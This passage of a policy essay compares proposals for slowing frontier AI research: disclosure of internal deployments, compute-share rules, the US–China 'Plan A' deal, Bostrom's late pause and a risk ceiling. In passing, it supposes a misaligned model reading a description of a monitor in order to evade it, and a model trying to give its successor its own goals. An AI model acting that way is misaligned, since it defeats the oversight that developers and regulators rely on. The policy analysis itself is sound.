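The most specific proposal for reports on internal use is a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions about a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and the company's rules for it. They would give priority to four:

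1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds any?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how?

The second question is about the internal-public gap, and the fourth is about how far a company has automated its research. A lower-priority question is how much of the company's computing power for running models goes to those deployed internally.

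Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model in a way that is useful for pacing. They include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Other researchers usually mean a system that only its developer can use. Under that definition, a company could stop reporting on its main research model as soon as the model went on sale.

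Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. The second condition matters more if progress is fast, because models could improve a great deal within 90 days. But the company would have to decide which changes were significant, so it could avoid an early report more easily than a scheduled one.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues tie reports to new models instead. They say a company should write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in it that this is safe. The report could usually cover just the most capable or most dangerous model. The same format would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Maheshwari and colleagues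 would share most of the information about threats from insiders only with regulators.

Both proposals have to deal with secrecy. A description of a monitoring system could help someone, or a misaligned model that read it, evade the system. If a company announced that it had moved much more computing power into its own research, competitors might do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted auditors. IFP wants more made public. It would ask companies to publish how they divide their computing power and how their internal and public models compare, but it wouldn't make this a legal duty.

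A report can also be false. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can't easily check one without access to the models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. That seems too optimistic when a company believes that a few months' lead is worth billions of dollars. A record only helps if somebody later discovers the truth, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers. Wider access also helps, and in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

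### Checks on states

A government that suspects one of its own companies can seize documents, question staff under oath and prosecute the managers. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may make domestic enforcement possible today without new technology. Neither the United States nor China can use these powers against the other's government.

A state can also cheat in ways that would be difficult for a company. It can tamper with chips before anyone installs them, replace the meters and keep inspectors out of buildings. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project might go to prison for treason, so whistleblowers are a much weaker safeguard. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks an international agreement would need sturdier hardware, such as network taps and data centres restricted to inference. Each side would also have to trust the instruments. IFP wants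 the US government to help develop them, but concedes that this could reduce other countries' confidence in them.

Inspecting declared data centres achieves little if a country has large undeclared ones, where a secret project could overtake a leader that had paused. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for such sites with satellites, infrared sensors, spies and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material. They would need to look outside China too, since the White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, on Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand.

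IFP cites as a precedent Project Vela, which the United States set up to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Vela is an encouraging example of what governments can build when they have to, but nuclear explosions can be detected from a great distance. Improvements in training algorithms give off no such signal, and they make a hidden data centre of a given size more dangerous every year.

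IFP thinks a reliable agreement between the US and China would currently have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. The AI Futures Project similarly expects that an agreement made without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Better tools would let the two countries restrict research while still running the models that hospitals and businesses use. Without these tools, states may find it harder to agree on a limited slowdown than on a complete stop.

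### Does the easiest limit to check slow research least?

Anyone can check whether a company is obeying a limit on release, but a company that obeys it can still use its newest model to build the next one. A waiting period acts directly on that feedback loop, but checking compliance requires auditors who can read activity records and judge what the work was for. Governments may be tempted to regulate what they can easily observe. The MONITOR Act requires a licence at the point of release, and the voluntary US review also focuses on release.

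Compute limits are an exception to the pattern. They need inspectors inside, but the inspectors would mostly be counting. The 70/25 rule would slow progress by a factor of about 2.2 under the earlier assumptions. Limits on customers' agents are an exception in the other direction, since they are the hardest to check and barely affect AI research.

How easily outsiders can check a rule also depends on how lawmakers write it. Enforcing "no capability research with the new model" requires thousands of judgements, while enforcing "no access for the research teams" requires a list of accounts. Similarly, an order to use every chip for customers is easier to check than a rule with exemptions for safety research. But the rules that are easier to check block useful work along with dangerous work. That may be acceptable for a few months, though companies and safety researchers would have good reason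 to resist such rules if they lasted for years.

If a government had to slow AI research in 2027, its best option would probably be a rule on how companies divide their computing power, checked by auditors inside the companies. The same auditors could also enforce a blunt waiting period, since they would already have access to the records. They would need the authority to see how each company divides its computing power, which no voluntary arrangement so far clearly gives them.

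## Proposals that slow one quantity and let another run

A rule on how companies divide their computing power would slow research while letting customers keep using the models they have. Four fuller plans would also slow one quantity and let another grow, but they differ on what should keep growing and when the slowdown should start.

### Moving resources once a threshold is crossed

IFP would not slow anything yet. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that analysts first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, and at what level. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would get incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers with existing models or building new applications like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes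 of proteins. The company could also do research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by preparing society for them.

Fist and colleagues think this could slow the riskiest research without slowing innovation overall, because the same scarce chips and engineers would be producing something else. Even that research could still go much faster than it does today. The aim would be to avoid daily jumps the size of Mythos Preview's.

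They also give five criteria for anything the government does to prepare. A measure should:

1. apply only to AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or be clearly useful anyway, if automated research turns out to be harmless;
4. not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
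5. not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion rules out imposing the 70/25 compute shares today, because companies would bear the cost even if research never accelerated out of control, but it allows incident reports and better cyber defences. The fourth helps to explain why a paper about slowing down also recommends tighter chip controls and more help against distillation, since the US risks less by holding back later if it is further ahead.

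The plan's main weakness is that it has no thresholds yet. Fist and colleagues leave open which research activities should count, where the freed resources would do the most good and how much time officials would have to decide. They could have very little. If capability were doubling every two months, Anthropic's models would have become about 2.4 times as capable during METR's eleven-week assessment. METR's estimate was also too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of, say, 1.8 times its earlier pace.

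The incentives are also vague. A company that believes it is months away from automating its research may value its lead more than any subsidy. Fist and colleagues think that only elected leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate such a shift of resources and that the US government doesn't yet have the institutions to do it.

### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", proposes a deal under which the United States and China would act together before the research loop runs away. It is a year-by-year story, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal and would have arrived in 2030 without it. The story assumes that the American government makes good choices, but everyone else acts in their own interest and may try to cheat, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing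 Plan A* explains.

In *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its AI computing power. All new training then stops for a time, probably with checks that data centres are running only existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules, and companies have to publish their algorithms. The two governments also set a ceiling on capability, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

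Customers could keep using AI under the deal that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centres that train models would publish logs of what they were doing, while those that serve customers would carry on much as they do today and conversations would stay private. The deal can leave ordinary use alone because running an existing model doesn't produce a stronger one unless somebody uses it for research.

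Letting deployment continue means the deal gives up far fewer of AI's benefits. Kokotajlo thinks that even if nobody ever trained another model, people would spend the next two decades finding uses for the current ones, with an effect comparable to the internet's. The economy changes much more in Plan A's scenario, where it grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the rest live well on a public dividend. Plan A would therefore slow the research loop without doing much to slow the loss of jobs. A dividend alone would not satisfy anyone who worries that people without work will also lose their political influence.

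Plan A also lets the number of chips grow quickly while governments hold back new algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, defends this partly on the grounds that algorithms leak more easily than chips. Extra chips would also let developers reach the same capability with safer but less efficient methods, whose extra computing needs are called a "safety tax".

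Publishing research should weaken the motive to race, much as in the 70/25 proposal, and help other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company has a large lead. But secret projects could read the research too. The co-author estimates that they could use about 38% of all progress if companies published their training code and algorithms, and 7% under the strictest secrecy. In return, the outside world would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with almost none under strict secrecy.

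One critic commenting under the announcement argued that open research would probably lead to an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The critic's worry is serious, because rules about giant data centres would achieve little after such a discovery.

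A secret project would be small at first. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using only the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a runaway loop. The co-author still sees about a 20% risk that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on course to do so.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan's deal is incomplete because it explains how the governments would monitor everyone's chips but not how they would decide what to allow. Suppose American officials think the next model is safe and Chinese officials don't. The ceiling could stay where it is for years if either side can veto the model, but without a veto it doesn't constrain either country.

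### If the deal breaks down

One co-author estimates about a 50% chance that such a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, which is nearly 7% a year at a constant rate. By then, the chips built up under the deal could make a runaway loop far faster than it would otherwise be.

The AI Futures Project's solution is *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing the deal. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the US. The US would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. Each country could then seize the other's data centres without firing missiles at its cities, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before they were captured. Both sides would keep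 a reserve of chips, in roughly the proportions they had before the deal.

Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and a runaway loop might not last much longer. Troops might defend the data centres, and the cheating country could also copy its models elsewhere before it lost the data centres.

But its main concern is that nobody would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works when fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking. Plan A requires the country that has kept its word to attack, even though it would then lose its own data centres. China would have particularly little reason to attack. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's computing power to America's 35%, but only 8% of the reserves to America's 80%. By starting the destruction, China would go from more than half as much computing power as the US to a tenth as much. To stop the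 cheat from rebuilding quickly, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it seems strange in a plan meant to keep people in control of AI. Limiting chips from the start looks better because, as Forethought points out, governments can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy chips they already have.

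*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stricter limits. Countries would halt dangerous advances in capability until somebody could build superintelligence safely, but people could still use current AI applications. The co-author prefers Plan A partly because of the 50% estimate, since a halt that might collapse within ten years should produce as much safety research as possible while it lasts. In its replies to critics, the AI Futures Project called a full stop a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

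The project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers the alternatives worse.

### Bostrom's late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) concludes that under many assumptions it is best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

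He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom first compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

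(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This does not mean that people should accept a 97% risk if they could reduce it by waiting.

His next model therefore adds time. People die at a constant rate before the launch, and safety research gradually lowers the risk of the launch itself. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than roughly

yearly death rate × chance that a launch succeeds

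A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the same 40 years of remaining life. If the risk starts at 50%, these assumptions give the following delays:

| Time for safety research to halve the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 3.9 years |
| 5 years | 8.8 years |
| 20 years | 5.9 years |
| 50 years | None |

Bostrom also finds that the longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime.

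Once a successful launch offers much longer or better lives, improving those lives further hardly changes the launch date, because the date depends mainly on people's chance of living to see them. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, but it can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better than life now.

The death rate matters more. The table assumes a constant 2.5% a year, which gets the average lifespan right but exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay, because the real rate is about 0.75%. Using 0.75% raises the best delay in the table's second row from 3.9 years to about 5.7.

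The case for pausing late depends on when safety research works best. Suppose a launch carries a 20% risk, and research halves that risk every ten years before the finished system exists, but every six months once researchers can study the system itself. A two-year pause before the system exists would cut the risk to about 17%, while the same pause afterwards would cut it to about 1%. The same number of people would die during either pause. Amodei similarly said that a slowdown in 2023 would have been largely wasted.

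Bostrom notes that in his 2003 work, where he also gave weight to future generations, he reached the very different conclusion that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

### Danger before the pause begins

The model also places all the risk at launch. Bostrom recognises that there may be no single moment of launch, and expects the reasoning to carry over to a gradual one. But some of the risk arises before deployment, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If a quarter of the 20% risk comes from building and testing the system, a pause after that would leave a 5% risk even if it eliminated all the launch risk.

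A late pause would also make the hidden surge worse. Companies would race through the stage at which AI automates research, and by the time they paused, the best internal model would be far ahead of anything the public had used. Governments would then have to stop its owner from using it, even for internal research, when the model was more valuable than ever.

Plan A also includes a late pause, at the level of top human experts, for much the same reason: systems that capable can help with safety research. The proposals differ on how to get there. A fast route is fine if people can examine the finished system and trust what they find. They may not be able to if earlier models wrote the training data and the tests, and slowing down on the way then becomes much more important.

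Bostrom warns that badly made pauses could do more harm than good. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes several ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early can use up political support and a lead over rivals while chips accumulate. Researchers may also spend it studying the wrong kind of AI, as they would have in a long pause before the Transformer existed. The paper gives one co-author's guesses for the chance of a great future: 20% with no slowdown, 50% with ten years of crude compute caps, and 95% with ten years of Plan A carried out well. The last guess assumes that the deal holds.

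### A ceiling on risk

A government could also cap the risk that companies create and let them choose what to slow. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal form of regulation within one country, if a government could do it competently. Several outside organisations would get the same access to a company as its employees have. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's plans for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company whose average exceeded the cap would have to change its plans.

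The project illustrates this with made-up numbers. At full speed, three companies need 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The assessors think there is a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way, and that a ceiling could reduce it to about 40% without letting China overtake. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same risk *x*, then

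(1 − x)⁵⁴ = 0.6

and *x* is about 0.9%, or roughly 1% a month for each company. At full speed it would have been about 2.5%.

The example assumes the transition still takes 18 months. If the ceiling lengthened it to 30 months and each company ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would be about 60%, well above the target. The government would have to lower the monthly ceiling as the transition got longer, or cap the total risk for the whole period.

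Even 1% a month is a very high risk to permit. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The 1% ceiling works out to an hourly risk about 14,000 times as high for each company, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The project accepts this because it thinks the alternative is worse, and says that even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve.

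A ceiling has a big advantage over fixed compute shares when something goes wrong. Suppose a company catches its best model trying to give the next one its own goals. Under the 70/25 rule, the company could keep using the model for research within its 5%. Under a ceiling, the assessors would raise their estimate, and the company would probably have to withdraw the model until it fixed the problem. The company would also have a reason to pay for better monitoring or for safer but less efficient methods. It could move quickly while the risk was low and save the extra time for the later stages, where a constant compute share adds the least time.

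All of this depends on the risk estimates. METR's joint report on the leading companies gives no numerical ones, and even a long period without a disaster would be weak evidence of which assessors were right. The chance of getting through 50 company-months without a disaster would be about 60% if the true risk were 1% per company-month, and still about 22% if it were 3%.

Companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a government could press them for a higher figure for a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to manipulate this way. Short-term estimates might also miss the harm from a rival stealing the model, and give companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years. The AI Futures Project concedes that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate. That seems a good reason to start with compute shares for the next year or two, while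 assessors publish estimates that aren't yet binding.

### The four plans side by side

| | IFP's reallocation | Plan A | Bostrom's late pause | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it slows | Dangerous automated research, after a threshold | The runaway research loop, then all progress beyond top-expert level | Full deployment of the finished system | Whatever creates too much risk |
| What can grow | Use of existing models, new applications and safety research | Chips, public use, and capability up to a shared ceiling | Capability and internal use, until the pause | Anything that assessors consider safe enough |
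| Internal-public gap | Probably narrows after the threshold | Narrows | Widens, and is greatest during the pause | Could go either way |
| Main risks covered | Cyber and biological attacks, loss of control, concentration of power | Loss of control, concentration of power and war, with some help for misuse and job loss | A disastrous launch, and deaths from disease and ageing while people wait | AI takeover, and other catastrophes if they have their own ceilings |
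| What outsiders must verify | Whether a company has crossed the threshold, and where its resources go next | Where nearly all AI chips are, and what happens in training | That nobody is using the finished system beyond agreed tests | That assessors see everything relevant and are independent |

A country could adopt parts of these plans in sequence. IFP's reporting measures would give assessors better information, and practice with compute shares at home would help it prepare for an international deal. In August, Kokotajlo said in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that he may regret writing a story in which almost nothing important happens until the US and China agree. He now thinks China would be more likely to join if the US had already begun to regulate its own companies well.
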